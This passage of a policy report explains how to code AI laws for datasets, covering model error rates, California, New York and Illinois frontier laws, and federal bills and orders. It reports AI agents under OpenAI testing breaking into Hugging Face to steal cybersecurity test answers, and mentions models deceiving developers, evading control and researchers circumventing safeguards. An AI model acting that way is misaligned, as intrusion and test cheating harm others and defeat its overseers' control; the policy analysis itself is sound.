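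Although that answer was honest, a researcher who copied it into a dataset would record a false absence. The risk is greatest for countries with few documents. Of the 242 documents, 95 come from North America, 13 from eleven African jurisdictions, and six from four South American ones. Ford and colleagues suggest asking about each country separately and combining the answers afterwards, which suits a dataset because each country needs its own row anyway.

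When the system finds nothing for an EU member state, it searches EU legislation instead, which could also fill those rows with the wrong law. This helps a lawyer in Dublin, but someone counting national laws might attribute an EU law to Ireland.

The grades also do not measure legal accuracy. For example, the system correctly explained the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law but scored only 0.5 for faithfulness, because the search had returned sentence fragments. Ford and colleagues are now testing the system with legal researchers and policy analysts.

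### Machine drafts and translations

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a model more cautiously, to draft AGORA's summaries but not its tags. The flag on unreviewed drafts turns off once an annotator finishes the record, even if the second reader has not seen it. A careful user would therefore also filter on the validation column.

The Observatory considers the drafts generally reliable but intends them for skimming, not analysis. The main danger is omissions like the one in its SB 53 summary, because a summary can leave something out even when every sentence in it is accurate. The Observatory may later have a model propose tags for segments too. The flag's name, "Summaries and tags include unreviewed machine output", already covers that possibility, so anyone downloading a new version should check whether people still assign the tags.

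Machine translations of foreign laws need checking too. Translating the result back into the original language can miss an error if the second translation reverses it. For example, a word meaning "should" could be translated as "must" and then back to the original word. The supporting quotation for a foreign law should therefore come from the original text, with the translation beside it.

### Why models overcount rare provisions

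When a provision is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than correct ones. For example, a model coding 1,000 laws might find 90 percent of those containing a given rule but also wrongly flag 2 percent of those without it.

| | Rare rule (in 10 laws) | Common rule (in 400 laws) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Total flagged | 29 | 372 |
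| Share of flagged laws that have the rule | 31% | 97% |

The total is 7 percent too low for the common rule. For the rare rule, it is nearly three times the true number, because the model can wrongly flag any of the 990 laws that lack the rule. The model's overall accuracy on the rare rule is still 98 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 percent.

False positives can create an apparent trend where none exists. MultiState counted 634 state AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. If none of them required outside audits, a model that wrongly flagged 2% of bills as requiring them would flag about 13 in the first year and 24 in the second. A chart of these results would appear to show interest in audits almost doubling.

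If the researcher knows the error rates, a formula can correct the total:

true share = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *q* is the share of laws flagged, *f* is the rate of false flags and *s* is the share of true cases found. In the example, the formula gives (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or about 1 percent, which is the right answer of 10 laws. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If the researcher had estimated *f* at 1 percent, the formula would give 21 laws, and at 2.5 percent it would give five. Telling those rates apart would require checking many hundreds of laws by hand, so reading all 29 flagged laws is quicker.

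Reading the laws that the model selected removes the false positives but doesn't find the one law it missed, which is among the 971 it rejected. A random sample of 100 rejected laws has about a one-in-ten chance of including it. A sample with no missed laws would still be compatible with up to about 3 percent of the rejected laws, or 29, being misses.

A single labelling mistake matters most when the finding is that no jurisdiction has adopted a rule. For example, Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and one wrong label would overturn that finding.

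### A checking procedure

For a rare provision such as the outside audit, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Build a test set by hand, with true cases and near misses. The Illinois Act, Illinois's HB4705 and the first print of New York's RAISE Act all provide for outside audits. California's SB 53 and New York's S. 8828 do not, though S. 8828 mentions third-party assessment. Keep some of the set back, and don't look at the model's answers on that part while revising the codebook.
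2. Run the model with the definitions of terms attached, and require a quotation and section number for every "yes". Repeat the run with neutral category names.
3. Use a program to check each quotation against the official text of the right version. A quotation from the RAISE Act's first print is genuine but was never law.
4. Have a person read every law the model flags. If a common provision produces too many, read a random sample and report the error rate.
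5. Search the rejected laws for words such as "auditor", "independent" and "third party", and run a second model on them. Read any law that either method picks out, then a random sample of the rest.
6. Enter the remaining laws as "not found by model". Change this to a confirmed absence only after a person has completed the search.
7. After any change to the codebook, rerun everything, then score the result once on the part of the test set kept back. If that leads to more changes, the next score needs new laws.
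8. Publish the model's exact version, the instructions, and the numbers of correct, false and missed labels for each provision. Mark every record with who or what last checked it.

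## State laws on frontier models and other AI in the United States

California, New York and Illinois are the only states with laws on frontier models. States enacted 144 AI laws of all kinds in 2025 alone, by MultiState's count. Most state laws deal with a particular use of AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the subjects that states have taken up. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The table gives one example from each of five areas.

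| Subject | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots must remind users known to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI |
| Health | Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk with clients as a therapist |
| Pricing | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) | Businesses must tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price |
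| Hiring | Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it in employment decisions |
| High-risk decisions | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI |

State laws on AI chatbots, pricing and hiring mostly apply to the company that runs the chatbot, sets the price or hires the worker, regardless of the size of the model it uses. Frontier laws apply to the company that trains a very large model, however its customers use it, so a company that trains such a model and also sells a chatbot can be subject to both kinds of law.

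Colorado's AI law covers an unusually wide range of decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators voted to postpone it to 30 June 2026. They were still debating its content at the time, so anyone coding the law for a dataset should check the 2026 session laws before marking the original text as in force.

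### What the three frontier laws have in common

The frontier laws use nearly the same definitions. They cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so further training can push a model over the threshold after its release. The $500 million test for "large" developers uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

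All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and include summaries of their risk assessments in the report on each model. They send the state separate summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

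The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. None of the laws sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Gluck points out that the California and New York laws don't require any specific test, and neither does the Illinois law. Each company chooses its own standards and is then legally required to meet them.

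All three laws define catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and the model's conduct. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
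- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Some summaries misstate this definition of catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) counted only deaths, which would leave out an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, although the statutes require both the harm and one of the kinds of conduct. On its reading, any model likely to evade its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could do little damage.

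### The records side by side

The table is based on the enacted texts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315. Duties marked "large" apply only to large frontier developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a frontier model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Anyone who trains a frontier model |
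| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large) | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As in California |
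| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | As in New York |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
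| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Disclosure statement and fee (large) | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | For employees who deal with safety risks | None | For employees who deal with safety risks, plus a wider rule for all employees |
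| Annual outside audit (large) | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty (large) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

### When and where the duties apply

As of December 2026, California's law is the only one in effect. Its plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, applies only if legislators fund it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's codified text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

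Davis Wright Tremaine's list of Illinois requirements that start in 2027 includes only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules. Incident reports, reports on new models and summaries of internal risk also start in 2027, because the Act sets no later date for them.

From 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, but it doesn't require them to have a framework until 2028. This gap should make little practical difference, since California already requires the same companies to have one.

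New York's RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to the state. This limit probably excludes few major developers, because most offer their models nationwide. However, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that it gives the act a better chance than SB 53 of surviving a challenge under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

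California and Illinois also prevent cities from making their own rules for frontier models. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

### Reporting and registration

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in both length and starting point. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's rule is nearly the same. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't define discovery. A company that had good reason on 1 March to believe an incident had occurred would have to report it by 4 March in New York and Illinois, but could wait until at least 16 March in California.

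Developers also have more freedom in California over how often they report risks from internal use. They can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the regulator has to agree to the change.

Only New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, including former owners from the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so many public companies would have no owners to list.

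Developers share the cost of running the system, and the regulator can fine them $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. Under both laws, developers file regardless of whether their models are safe, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Both states must publish the names of companies that file. California has no such list, so these will help researchers find out which companies the laws cover.

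New York's requirement to describe a framework "in detail" could also give its attorney general a stronger argument against a framework made up of general promises. Gluck does not discuss that phrase, but compares New York's "handles" with California's "approaches" and concludes that the difference may have no practical effect.

New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements through rulemaking, such as sending frameworks directly to the office or providing more information after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Illinois Act has no general rulemaking clause. Anyone coding these laws for a dataset therefore needs to track New York's regulations as well as its statutes.

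### The audit in Illinois

The Illinois audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, reports for new models, internal risk summaries and honest statements. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with section 15 on incident reporting or section 20 on whistleblower protection, so a company could pass its audit without anyone having examined whether it reported incidents on time.

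Auditors see unredacted copies of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. Their report must describe any material departures from the section's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have enough authority.

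State officials receive a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may still remove trade secrets and security details, so Illinois depends on the auditor's judgment for those parts.

California also considered audits. An August 2025 summary of SB 53 on LegiPlex, a bill tracker, describes annual audits by independent third parties, but the enacted law does not include them.

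### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

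The definition leaves out engineers who train models but have no safety role. California's general whistleblower law still protects them for reporting a violation. It may not protect them if they see a serious danger but no breach of any law.

Illinois copied the narrow definition, but its engineers are better protected. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. SB 315 adds protection for any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new Act. This addition is in an amendment near the end of the bill, so someone who read only the section headed "Whistleblower protections" would miss it.

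California's protection is also broader because the chapter on employees covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A member of a safety team could therefore report a dangerous smaller model to the attorney general, even though the company's framework doesn't have to cover it.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can also sue over retaliation themselves, ask a court for an order against the employer and recover their legal fees. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

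The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but it leaves other laws in place, including New York's general protections for employees. A catalogue should therefore mark a whistleblower rule specific to frontier AI as confirmed absent, without implying that employees are unprotected.

### Penalties and federal substitutes

In New York and Illinois, as in California, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The $1 million limit for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. California's statute allows no more than $1 million for any violation, although an article by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, gives the state's maximum for repeated violations as $10 million.

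New York's law also states that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. California's has no equivalent clause.

All three laws let companies follow a federal rule in place of some state duties if the state has approved the rule as equivalent or stricter. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois treats a company that follows an approved federal rule as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets that rule, but only if the rule also requires independent audits. A federal law on incident reporting alone could therefore replace the reporting duty in California and New York, but no duties in Illinois.

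### The bill California vetoed

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in August 2024. SB 1047 would have made companies test large models to make sure they did not harm people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*).

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly, including every copy under its control. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

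SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company had to identify the customer, assess whether it planned to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. None of the three enacted laws puts duties on these companies.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's members of Congress intervened over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

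Those objections can't fully explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 exactly a year later, since SB 53 has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how customers use a model. The main change was in what developers had to do. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow that report. A California State Assembly analysis calls the rewritten bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

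The shutdown rule shows how much the requirements were weakened. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Another California State Assembly analysis describes committee amendments that would have required them only to disclose whether they could do so. SB 53, as enacted, contains neither requirement.

### How SB 53 has worked so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had violated it when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reports that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

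OpenAI disputes the allegation. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the case would depend on what OpenAI's framework promised. The law can be enforced even if no harm has occurred, because outsiders can compare what a company promised publicly with what it later says it did.

A more serious test came on 16 July, when the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the models internally, and the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

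SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". Under the statute's definition, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. To count as harm from a catastrophic risk, the attack would have had to cause more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

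The closest match is the rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That rule applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute both conditions, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive. Gluck's chart of the California and New York laws adds "loss of property", which is not in the statutes, to the loss-of-control category. Those words might have brought the attack within the law.

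New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. SB 1047 might have helped, because it called for a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

For now, a dataset's enforcement field for SB 53 should read "no penalty found", with the date of the search. That entry doesn't show that companies have complied, because the attorney general can investigate without announcing it. Official reports should soon provide more evidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first incident report is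 due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. These reports will include little about events like the Hugging Face attack unless companies disclose such events voluntarily.

### Proposals since the summer of 2026

The attack led OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later found that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). Arnold and Llerena also want stronger requirements to share information about incidents.

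In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They list questions California still has to settle, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

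A new California bill addresses the second problem. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents as a way to keep safety in step with innovation. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives these details:

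- The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can use for recursive self-improvement.
- It targets the five fastest-moving companies.
- The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.
- Companies would file monthly safety reports, which an independent party would have to verify.

Choosing companies by how fast they are advancing would be a new approach. It could cover a developer whose best models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the bill would need a workable measure of speed. Independent checks of monthly reports would also be far more frequent than the yearly audit in Illinois.

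News reports differ on how strict California's proposed AI bills are. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced on 7 December, that includes emergency shutdown plans and a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits", which would restrict an activity rather than stop it. A coder needs the bills' text to decide which label applies and whether the reports describe the same bill. Until then, the safest entry is "introduced", with the provisions marked as unverified. Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign anything that passes.

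Two older frontier bills, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, are close to expiring. HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, lists three states with enacted frontier laws, and neither Michigan nor Massachusetts is among them. Michigan's legislative session ends at the end of 2026 and Massachusetts's in early January 2027. If the bills don't pass by then, their status in a catalogue should change from "introduced" to "expired", and any new version in 2027 should have its own record.

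## Federal bills, orders and voluntary commitments in the United States

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so a catalogue of federal options has to draw on bills, unpublished or leaked drafts, executive orders and company promises. These texts differ greatly in legal standing, and a dataset that treats them alike will mislead. But a dataset that includes only formal bills would miss much of the debate.

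### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Sponsors publish a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join.

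After seven weeks of comments, the two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the introduction to 23 July and shows that the bill went to two House committees, with no later action by September. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The table compares the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

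| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte, Trahan and four others, three from each party in all | The same six |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who must report incidents and publish a report on each new model | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue in the previous year | All frontier developers |
| "Large" developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
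| "Very large" developers | No such group | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, with minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Outside review | Licensed reviewers check compliance and adequacy (large) | Yearly compliance audit (large); licensed reviewers also assess adequacy at least every six months (very large) |
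| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Federal power over release | None, apart from court orders to comply | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Duties on developers in three subject areas |
| Expiry | Framework, reporting and review duties, and preemption, end after three years | None |
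| Status | Never introduced | Introduced, in committee |

The FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewers would go beyond the compliance audit in Illinois by also judging whether a company's framework is good enough. The test is whether the company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk. If the reviewer recommends changes, the company would have 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill sets no penalty simply for declining the recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

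King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this design because it leaves technical judgment to reviewers instead of fixing standards in a statute. The system's success would depend on having enough independent reviewers. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market for reviewers every year.

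The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than the states'. It includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the FRONTIER Act might have required a report, depending on how "loss of control" is interpreted. The bill does not define the term.

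The bill would not cover the capable models that developers now train with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only Congress could add them, because the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

Anyone extracting these texts with a program should check the threshold by eye, because the stored text of the PDF files gives it as "1026" in the June draft and "10✖26" in the July bill. Taken literally, either figure would cover practically every AI model ever trained.

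### Who could block a release

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too urgent.
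2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The Secretary can then make a formal finding and issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

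Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

In September, the Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they had published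 no text.

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

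All three proposals would get a "yes" in a column headed "federal power to block models", which would hide how they differ. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect and the company must then contest it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court before it could block the model. The reported terms of the Senate bill are closer to the FRONTIER Act, since the company would have to sue. A useful record would therefore show who decides first, what they must find and how long the order lasts.

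OpenAI proposed a weaker federal role in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes its blueprint, which would require the government to evaluate the most capable models but would not let it stop their release. A dataset needs to code this arrangement separately from voluntary testing and from a power to block release.

The federal government has already influenced model releases without a new statute. In June it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers had found ways around the models'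 safeguards.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would limit such improvised action. Federal officials, including the president, could use only that section to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export licence requirement might still be lawful if the department gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a rival country. The bill would therefore give the government a formal power and take away some informal ones, and a coder should record the two effects separately.

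### The executive orders and the White House accord

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to draft legislation that would override those laws. State attorneys general objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. The preemption field for this order should read "none", with a note about the lawsuits and the request for legislation.

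The June 2026 order, number 14409, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of frontier models before release. According to Mills, it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies must follow the order, but developers can decline to take part. A coder who saw the word "shall" and recorded a duty on developers would misclassify the arrangement as mandatory. Mills dates the order 2 June, while Khan's account implies 1 June. The Federal Register, where the government publishes its orders, should settle the date.

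On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

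If the companies keep to that date, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois audit duty starts. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company can hire an auditor without completing an audit. A dataset should record this as a pledge and exclude it from any count of audit laws. It should have separate fields for the promised date, the date the company hired an auditor and what the auditor examined.

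The accord's name also creates a problem for keyword searches. An order signed the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The legal definition did not change. For federal documents from October 2026 onwards, it is safer to search for both terms, because a search for "artificial intelligence" alone could miss new documents and make federal activity appear to fall.

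### Coding texts of different standing

Schwab and colleagues record the type of instrument and the wording of a duty in separate fields, which prevents most confusion between mandatory wording and legal force. For example, the FRONTIER Act uses "shall" throughout but is still only a bill.

| Text | Standing in December 2026 | Who has to act now | How to code it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since revised | Nobody | Code the provisions from the text and link it to the FRONTIER Act as an earlier version |
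| FRONTIER Act | Introduced bill | Nobody | Code the provisions and record each committee or floor action |
| Senate draft | Known from news reports | Nobody | Enter only the reported terms, with the date and source, and mark the rest "text not public" |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, with changes promised | Nobody | Code the leaked version, list Anthropic as the author and leave the legislative sponsor empty |
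| June 2026 order | Executive order | Federal agencies | Code agencies' duties as binding and developers' participation as voluntary |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Nobody by law; companies have promised to act | Record what each company promised and whether it has done so |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Instruction to one company | Anthropic | Code as binding, but keep separate from rules for the whole industry |

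A catalogue should never record a provision as confirmed absent from a bill whose text is unpublished. The Reuters account of the Senate talks might omit whistleblower protection because the bill has none, or because nobody mentioned it to the reporter. The text of the FRONTIER Act is available, so a reader can check all nine sections and confirm that nothing protects employees from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* goes further and objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Whistleblowers could still use the bill's confidential channel for critical safety incidents, which is open to any member of the public, but a company can violate the law without causing such an incident.

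The June draft and the July bill should have separate rows but share an identifier, like the versions of New York's RAISE Act. The bill's number can cause duplicates because Congress writes it as H.R. 9925 and LegiScan writes it as HB9925.

Many catalogues are built around bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, gives each one a status such as "Introduced" or "Passed Senate". That works well for following legislation, but a study limited to introduced bills would misstate the federal options in several ways:

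- It would include the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models but miss the Senate's duty of care, Anthropic's requirement to go to court first and OpenAI's evaluations without a veto.
- It would miss the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, and so the idea of overriding state laws temporarily.
- It would show a proposed federal audit duty but not the auditors that six companies have promised to hire this month.
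- It would suggest that federal control over releases is still only a proposal, although the government used export licensing in June.

The study would also need to find every introduced bill. Mills mentions the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, which should have its own record once someone has checked the official text. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes two other proposals, both from March. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", while House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' right to pass their own laws. Blackburn's text was a discussion draft, so a dataset of introduced bills would include the GUARDRAILS Act but omit her proposal.

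Broad labels can mislead users even about a bill that every catalogue includes. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) labels the FRONTIER Act a "Testing requirement", the same label it gives the Illinois law. A user who filtered by that label would see two similar measures and might not realise that the federal one could stop Illinois from enforcing its audit rule.

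### Should federal law override the states?

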